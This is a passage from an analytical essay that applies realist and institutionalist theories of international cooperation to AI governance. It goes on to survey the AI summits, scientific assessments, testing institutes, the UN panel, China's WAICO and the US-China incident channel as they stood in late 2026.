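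But the United States and China lead in AI, and each may care little about how it compares with any third country. In the example, relative gains count against the deal again once A gives B more than two-thirds of its attention. At nine-tenths, A accepts only if *k* is below about 2.9. Snidal's result is encouraging for a broad standards body or for Belfield's club of American allies, but much less so for a plan that needs the United States and China to accept limits on each other's terms.

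Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, explained states' concern with relative gains by the constraints they face, whereas earlier writers had assumed different preferences. As Mearsheimer (1994) summarises Powell's model in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, states worry about relative gains when the technology of war makes it possible to attack with few losses, and largely stop worrying when an attack would bring losses so heavy that force is no longer at issue. Mearsheimer doubted that this would help much, because offensive weapons are hard to tell from defensive ones and the superpowers competed intensely even after nuclear arsenals had made an attack suicidal. He added that military strength depends on economic strength, so a state has reason to watch its rival's commercial gains as well.

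His last point applies especially to AI, because a model that writes commercial software can also look for flaws in an enemy's networks. Realists still have to explain how a gain becomes a threat. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) criticises them for leaving this step unclear. A six-month lead in AI would be dangerous if the leader could use it to disable its rival's nuclear forces, but it would matter far less if the rival could catch up with its defences intact. On Powell's reasoning, the prospects for an agreement depend on which of these outcomes governments expect.

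Grieco did not accept either reply. *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993) sets out the dispute. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the problem, and Snidal answered with another proof that did not rely on them. Grieco thought Powell's model constructive but said it left out other reasons a state might care about a gap in gains. Mearsheimer mentions one such reason, the theory that a country prospers by helping its own firms get ahead of foreign ones.

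There is evidence that governments do mind when a deal benefits another state more. Mearsheimer cites Krasner's finding that states negotiating over international communications worried a great deal about relative gains and hardly at all about cheating. He also cites Michael Mastanduno's study of American policy towards Japan on fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television, where relative gains again mattered more. If the United States worried about relative gains with an ally over television, it is unlikely to ignore them with China over AI. In 1984 Keohane mentioned only in passing that governments seeking status may resist unequal deals, but he later admitted to making "a major mistake by underemphasizing distributive issues".

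The objection applies to some proposals more than others. A cap on AI development would tend to keep the leading country ahead, so the country behind would object, as the Soviet Union did to the American atomic plan of 1946. The leader would object to sharing frontier models, because that would help the other country catch up. Exchanging accident reports benefits both sides roughly equally, as long as the reports do not reveal how the systems work.

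Concern about relative gains also makes cheating more tempting. In the repeated game described earlier, mutual compliance pays each state 3 and mutual cheating pays each 1, while a lone cheater gets 5 and its partner gets nothing. If *k* is 1, the cheater values its 5-point lead at another 5, so cheating is worth 10. Compliance now requires a discount factor of at least (10 − 3)/(10 − 1), or 0.78, instead of 0.5. If cheating stays hidden for three rounds, the required discount factor rises to 0.92. Realist states would find an agreement harder to keep, but they would also have more use for inspectors who find violations quickly.

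### Do institutions only reflect power?

Mearsheimer's broader charge is that institutions do little by themselves. He wrote that realists regard them as a reflection of the distribution of power, with "no independent effect on state behavior". His own conclusion was slightly milder, that they have "minimal influence". He granted that NATO had helped to prevent a third world war, but he saw it as an American tool for dealing with the Soviet threat and attributed the peace to the balance of power behind it. By the same reasoning, an AI agency would do whatever Washington and Beijing already wanted, and stop when they no longer wanted it.

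Keohane and Martin (1995) replied in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* that, for a given distribution of power and interests, the existence of an institution makes a difference. They had never claimed that institutions could work regardless of power. They asked why governments would put money and reputation into bodies that change nothing. They also noted that in 1990 Mearsheimer had expected NATO to fall apart and the European Community to weaken without the Soviet threat. By 1995 the Community had become the European Union and admitted three more countries, and NATO was studying enlargement. In a separate reply, John Ruggie added that American officials after 1945 had pursued specific institutional aims, including NATO and European unification, despite opposition from realists at home.

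Governments' investment in international institutions shows that they expect some benefit, but it does not prove that the institutions work. Keohane and Martin themselves mention that the benefit might be to "pacify inattentive publics". A government under pressure to act on AI could found an agency for that reason and give it nothing to inspect.

The two sides also disagreed about what would count as evidence. Mearsheimer wanted cases of cooperation that, without an institution, fear of cheating would have prevented, and he found hardly any. He noted that the International Energy Agency had failed in the oil crisis of 1979, although its members were friendly democracies. In the Falklands War of 1982, Britain made concessions on the European Community's budget and farm policy to persuade its reluctant European partners to keep up sanctions on Argentina. Mearsheimer thought this was an easy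 bargain that Britain could have struck without the Community.

Keohane and Martin answered that the bargain had provoked public protests in some countries, and that the Community had supplied the link between sanctions and the budget. Its members had acted sooner than two nonmembers, the United States and Japan. Keohane and Martin also cited Ronald Mitchell's finding that international rules on ships' tanks sharply reduced the deliberate dumping of oil at sea. Other studies they cited found that the European Court of Justice had extended European law deep into the law of member states, and that NATO's rules had kept its members' conventional forces more stable than the balance of power could explain.

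These cases make it hard to maintain that institutions never matter. But they all concern allies or matters of little military importance, and none shows an institution restraining two military rivals. The superpowers' arms control treaties are a closer parallel to AI, and Mearsheimer himself cites them as an example of cooperation between rivals. He accepts that rivals can cooperate when an agreement roughly reflects the distribution of power and satisfies their concerns about cheating. His realism therefore allows for an AI agreement between the United States and China if it meets those conditions.

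Keohane and Martin also argued that institutions can help to meet the first condition. Governments worried about relative gains need to know how the gains are being divided, and an institution can provide that information, for instance by disclosing members' military spending. It can also make one of several acceptable bargains stand out when governments disagree about which to choose. An AI agreement would need both kinds of help. Many different limits on training computation might leave every country better off than no limit, but each would suit some countries more than others, and governments would want to know whether a limit was letting a rival pull ahead.

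An agency could count each side's advanced chips, but measuring whose engineers were getting more out of each chip would be much harder. A government that learned its rival was gaining faster might also leave the institution sooner. Information about the division of gains helps only when both sides can accept the true division or are willing to change it.

### High compliance with undemanding treaties

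George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom gave a different reason for scepticism in their 1996 article *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They were answering scholars who had observed that states keep most of their treaties, usually without any threat of punishment, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and his co-authors accepted the observation but not the conclusion. States may comply because most treaties require little that they would not have done anyway. The article measures the "depth" of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. A deeper agreement usually offers a larger reward for cheating, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment.

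An AI treaty could easily achieve full compliance without restraining anyone. Suppose that governments banned training runs above 10²⁸ operations when no company planned one larger than 10²⁷. Inspectors would report perfect compliance, but no developer would have changed its plans. If companies later wanted to exceed the limit, the treaty would begin to constrain them without being amended, and its members would only then discover whether they had the means to enforce it.

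The argument weakens some of the evidence for an IAEA for AI, since many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no plans for a bomb when they promised not to build one. But it does not show that shallow agreements are useless. On Keohane's account, they can give governments the working contacts and confidence they need for harder ones. Mitchell's study also suggests that not all successful rules are shallow, since shipowners had to pay for different tanks. Those tanks were easy to inspect, whereas a ship can discharge oil where nobody is watching. For AI, this favours rules about data centres and chips over promises about how developers will behave.

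### Does the theory reach military rivals?

Liberal institutionalists had themselves noticed that governments cooperate less readily on security than on trade. Mearsheimer quotes at length from Charles Lipson's 1984 article *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, which describes a "special peril of defection" in military matters, where one side can gain a decisive advantage before the other responds. A country that loses one round of a trade dispute can raise its own tariffs in the next, but it may have no chance to retaliate after losing a war. A strategy such as tit for tat, which accepts an occasional loss to sustain long-run cooperation, is therefore very risky in military matters.

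Robert Jervis gave further reasons why states struggle to cooperate on security in *Security Regimes* (1982). States often take the same steps whether they intend to attack or only to defend themselves, and they find it hard to know what others are doing or how safe they are. He thought a security regime could form only if the great powers preferred a regulated world to one in which each acted alone, and believed that the others did too. None could believe that expansion was the best route to safety, and all had to see war and pursuing security alone as costly. His best example was the Concert of Europe, the system of great-power consultation that followed Napoleon's defeat. In AI, the counterpart of expansion is building the most capable system first. If either leading government believes that this is its best protection, Jervis's conditions are not met.

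Keohane and Martin argued that their theory applies to security as well as economics. Realists advise states to assume the worst because states cannot be sure of one another's intentions, but preparing for the worst is expensive. Reliable information would let states prepare for more likely outcomes, so it should be especially valuable in military affairs. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, had also favoured a single framework for both fields, partly because it would make the differences between them easier to see.

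That is a good reason to apply the theory to AI, though the theory's predictions are not necessarily hopeful. Much depends on how quickly a violator would benefit. If a secret training run gave its owner a modest advantage that rivals could match within a year, AI would resemble the repeated dealings that Keohane studied. But a single undetected violation could decide the competition if it gave the owner a permanent advantage, and the threat of later retaliation would then deter nobody.

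Even good information may not solve the whole problem. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that repeatedly decide how much to arm and whether to attack. Arming to deter an attack is costly, which makes peace less attractive to the state that pays for it. Its rival then has more reason to fear an attack and to arm in turn. This wasteful spending does not come from uncertainty about the other side's territorial aims. The two states can limit the competition, but only to the extent that neither comes to prefer war. An inspectorate could therefore confirm both governments' estimates of each other without stopping them from arming.

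Fearon had also pointed out in earlier work that a long future makes agreements easier to keep but gives each side a reason to hold out for better terms, because it will have to live with them for longer. This is a particular difficulty for AI because governments still have to create a regime. They may hold out longest over a treaty that could fix their relative positions for decades.

Both schools also treat states as the actors that matter. Lieshout defends this assumption for realists by arguing that states are the best equipped to use violence. The assumption fits nuclear weapons, which governments own, better than frontier AI, most of which belongs to companies. A government can keep a promise about AI only if it can control what those companies do, so a rival has to judge whether the government has that control as well as whether it is sincere.

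Keohane argued that states could build regimes without a hegemon partly because only a few states would need to cooperate, and AI has just two leading powers. But each of them then has only one serious rival to compare its gains with, and Snidal agreed with the realists that concern about relative gains can hinder cooperation when there are only two states.

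## Which AI institutions have states built, and what do they do?

By December 2026 governments had set up a series of summits, two international scientific assessments, a network of testing institutes, a new organisation in Shanghai, and a channel for the United States and China to warn each other of AI incidents. Nearly all of these exist to produce or exchange information, and none gives foreign or international inspectors a right to enter a country's data centres.

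### Four summits

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together and meet again, but accepted no limits on what anyone could build. A smaller group of countries, without China, also agreed with leading companies that government institutes would test new models before and after release on a voluntary basis.

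The AI summits came closest to producing a safety standard at Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company sets its own level and judges whether its models stay below it. In a separate statement, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, but China did not sign.

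France devoted much of its AI Action Summit in February 2025 to investment, jobs and public uses of AI. About sixty signatories, including China and India, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which did not include the shared thresholds discussed in Seoul. The United States and Britain declined to sign. Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. British officials complained that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and said too little about national security.

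India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, won the widest support. Around ninety countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, and this time the United States, Britain and China all endorsed it. The declaration deals mostly with access to AI, skills and economic growth, and its commitments are voluntary. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, nevertheless told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

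Downs and his co-authors would have predicted that the least demanding text would attract the most signatures. Still, the summits have had useful by-products, and the most lasting ones date from Bletchley.

### Assessing and testing frontier models

States have also set up the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared before the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About a hundred experts contribute, and some thirty governments, including China's, have nominated advisers. The report serves the function that Ho and colleagues called building consensus, though it covers risks much more fully than opportunities.

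Advisers comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, but the writers decide what goes in. At the IPCC, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Bengio's process is faster and gives governments less chance to distort the findings, as Ho and colleagues worried they might. But a government can more easily ignore a finding it never approved. The United States supported the first full edition and declined to back the second.

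The other by-product of the summits is a set of national institutes that test frontier models. Britain and the United States announced the first two around the time of the Bletchley summit. In November 2024 ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. In 2025 the British and American institutes and the network all dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

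The members' joint work is mainly to run the same evaluations on the same model and compare results. In the first such exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could produce different scores. An agreement on AI would need this kind of work, because two governments cannot hold each other to a limit on capabilities if their laboratories measure the same model differently. The network does safety research and preparatory work for standards. It has no authority over companies, and its members depend largely on developers to give them access voluntarily.

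### The UN panel and the Geneva Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has forty members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the members, and in February 2026 the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

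The panel reviews existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, excluding military uses. Each year it writes a summary report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. It therefore does the same job as Bengio's group, but for a wider audience and with more coverage of opportunities. With two assessments, readers can check one against the other, but both draw on a limited supply of experts, and a government that dislikes one can cite the other.

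The panel's first report was meant to inform the first Global Dialogue, which met in Geneva in July 2026. All UN members can attend the Dialogue, and companies, scientists and campaigners can join the discussion. Its co-chairs summarise what participants said, and it takes no binding decisions. It is one of the few places where countries without frontier developers can question countries that have them. The Dialogue is much larger than the small group of governments in which Keohane thought a new regime could form.

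### China's organisation in Shanghai

About ten days after the Geneva meeting, China launched its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. It has 29 founding members, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) and AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Their representatives signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Besides China, the members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia. None of these countries belongs to the network of testing institutes.

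The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres, who attended the signing, called it a "natural development" of an initiative Xi announced in 2023.

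These aims come closest to two of Ho and colleagues' functions, giving countries access to AI and helping governments apply standards. They don't include inspection. WAICO has a founding agreement but not yet a working programme, and its value to poorer members will depend on what China is prepared to share. If China offers them models and computing power, they will have a material reason to stay, which none of the summits has given them.

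### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Under President Trump, the two countries discussed AI again as part of their trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described an exchange in September 2026 as the first AI dialogue held under those consultations.

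A few days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November. They also agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House said that both sides would now refer to AI as "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but China's official news agency still called it artificial intelligence (Xinhua, *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The one-page Chinese statement gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

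Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the incident channel or what each side would have to tell the other. On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the channel was for "serious incidents". He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But in the remarks reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he did not specify how serious an incident had to be, how soon one side would have to warn the other, or who would staff the channel.

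A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union shows what a fuller version of the AI channel might contain. The two countries, which already had a hotline, promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and to give notice of certain missile launches. Each government then knew when failing to report would breach the agreement. Neither government using the AI channel can yet tell whether the other would have to report a model that escaped its developer's control, a theft of model weights, or an alarming result in a laboratory test. A government may also hesitate to report any of these, because a candid warning could reveal how capable its systems are.

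### Shenzhen, and the chip rule of the same week

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi asked for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

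Bessent's words leave it unclear which military decisions this understanding covers. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". The second phrase is much narrower and might exclude a single drone's choice of target. China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), has Xi calling for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. Such accounts are selective, so the omission doesn't show that Bessent was wrong. But if the two governments understood the conversation differently, neither can later hold the other to it. Checking compliance would be even harder, because the same drone can fly with or without a human approving its targets.

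Washington had meanwhile tightened its controls on chips. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued a new rule on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia. It took effect on the day he met Xi. The United States already banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and the new rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips in data centres outside China.

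According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that supplies companies based in China or certain other countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 16,000 units, so about 750 of them reach the limit. The ninety-day training run of 10²⁶ operations described earlier would need more than forty times as many. The rule therefore applies to Chinese customers who use far too little remote computing to train a frontier model with it.

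Data centres already above the limit have ninety days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though many American-owned buyers are exempt. The department says it added these requirements because chips might be diverted. Indonesia and Brazil are founding members of WAICO, so they now have to weigh American restrictions against whatever Shanghai offers. However, the rule formally removes an unenforced control on exporting the weights (the numbers that training produces) of some AI models.

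Controlling inputs is the one function of Ho and colleagues' eight that a government already performs forcefully. But the United States does it alone, to stay ahead of China, whereas Belfield wanted to supply chips to countries that an international agency had found compliant. Nobody has offered China access in exchange for accepting safety rules, and China may not be eager for such an offer. Bessent said that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, as China tries to build its own supply. He thought that effort was probably many years behind.

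Keohane would have expected a bargain to be easier when one department handles several issues. The American Treasury led the work on the incident channel and also wrote the chip rule with the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Yet neither government has announced any exchange of chips for safety commitments. The link has been looser, as when Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on one chip buyer to avoid a "blow up" with China.

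Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete. She said this makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They will also have tariffs to settle there, because their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

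### A regime complex

Political scientists call this sort of arrangement a "regime complex", meaning a set of overlapping institutions in one area of policy with no hierarchy among them. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in a 2004 article on plant genetic resources, where bodies concerned with farming, patents and biodiversity all made rules about the same seeds. On this view, a single AI agency is unlikely to take charge, because governments want different things, build on institutions they already have, and start new bodies when they dislike existing ones.

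Keohane himself came to see advantages in a loose set of institutions, or "regime complex". In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), he and Victor argued that one could be more useful than a single comprehensive treaty when interests diverge and nobody knows which policies will work. Willing governments can go ahead without waiting for the rest, and rules can differ between problems and change as knowledge improves. They added that a regime complex could also become chaotic or gridlocked, and proposed judging each one by criteria such as coherence, accountability and fairness.

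AI governance has shown some of that flexibility. The United States voted against the UN panel but still works with the testing network. China has no seat in the network, but it helps to advise Bengio's group and can talk to the United States directly. A single organisation that required all these countries to agree on its powers would probably not exist yet. Experimenting has also been useful, since the testers learned how unreliable their measurements were before any treaty depended on them.

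The best-known drawback of having several bodies is forum shopping, in which a government chooses whichever one suits it. In a 2020 article on whether to centralise AI governance, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp argued that a central body would make forum shopping harder and spare small states the expense of attending many meetings. But they also argued that it could be slow and hard to reform, and that a badly designed one might be worse than none. Large states can staff every forum and leave any of them, while small states may have to choose between forums in Geneva and Shanghai.

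Gaps are the more serious problem for frontier AI. Governments have set up bodies where agreement was easy, so two bodies now assess the science, but none handles compliance except under regional law. The European Commission can demand information from developers and fine them under the EU's AI Act, but it relies on courts and powers that the member states had already agreed to share. The UN panel's remit excludes military AI, and the understanding reported from Shenzhen has no known text. The table compares the four bodies that Ho and colleagues proposed with existing institutions.

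| Proposed body | Nearest existing bodies | What they do now | What no worldwide body does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | International AI Safety Report; UN scientific panel | Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Nothing major, though governments do not jointly approve the findings |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Testing network; summits; US-China dialogue | Compare test methods; collect voluntary promises | Set binding safety standards; monitor compliance; control inputs, which national export rules do instead |
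| Frontier AI Collaborative | WAICO, judging by its aims | Promise wider access and help for governments | Develop or buy frontier systems and share them |
| AI Safety Project | Testing network | Run joint evaluations | Pool researchers and computing power in one laboratory |
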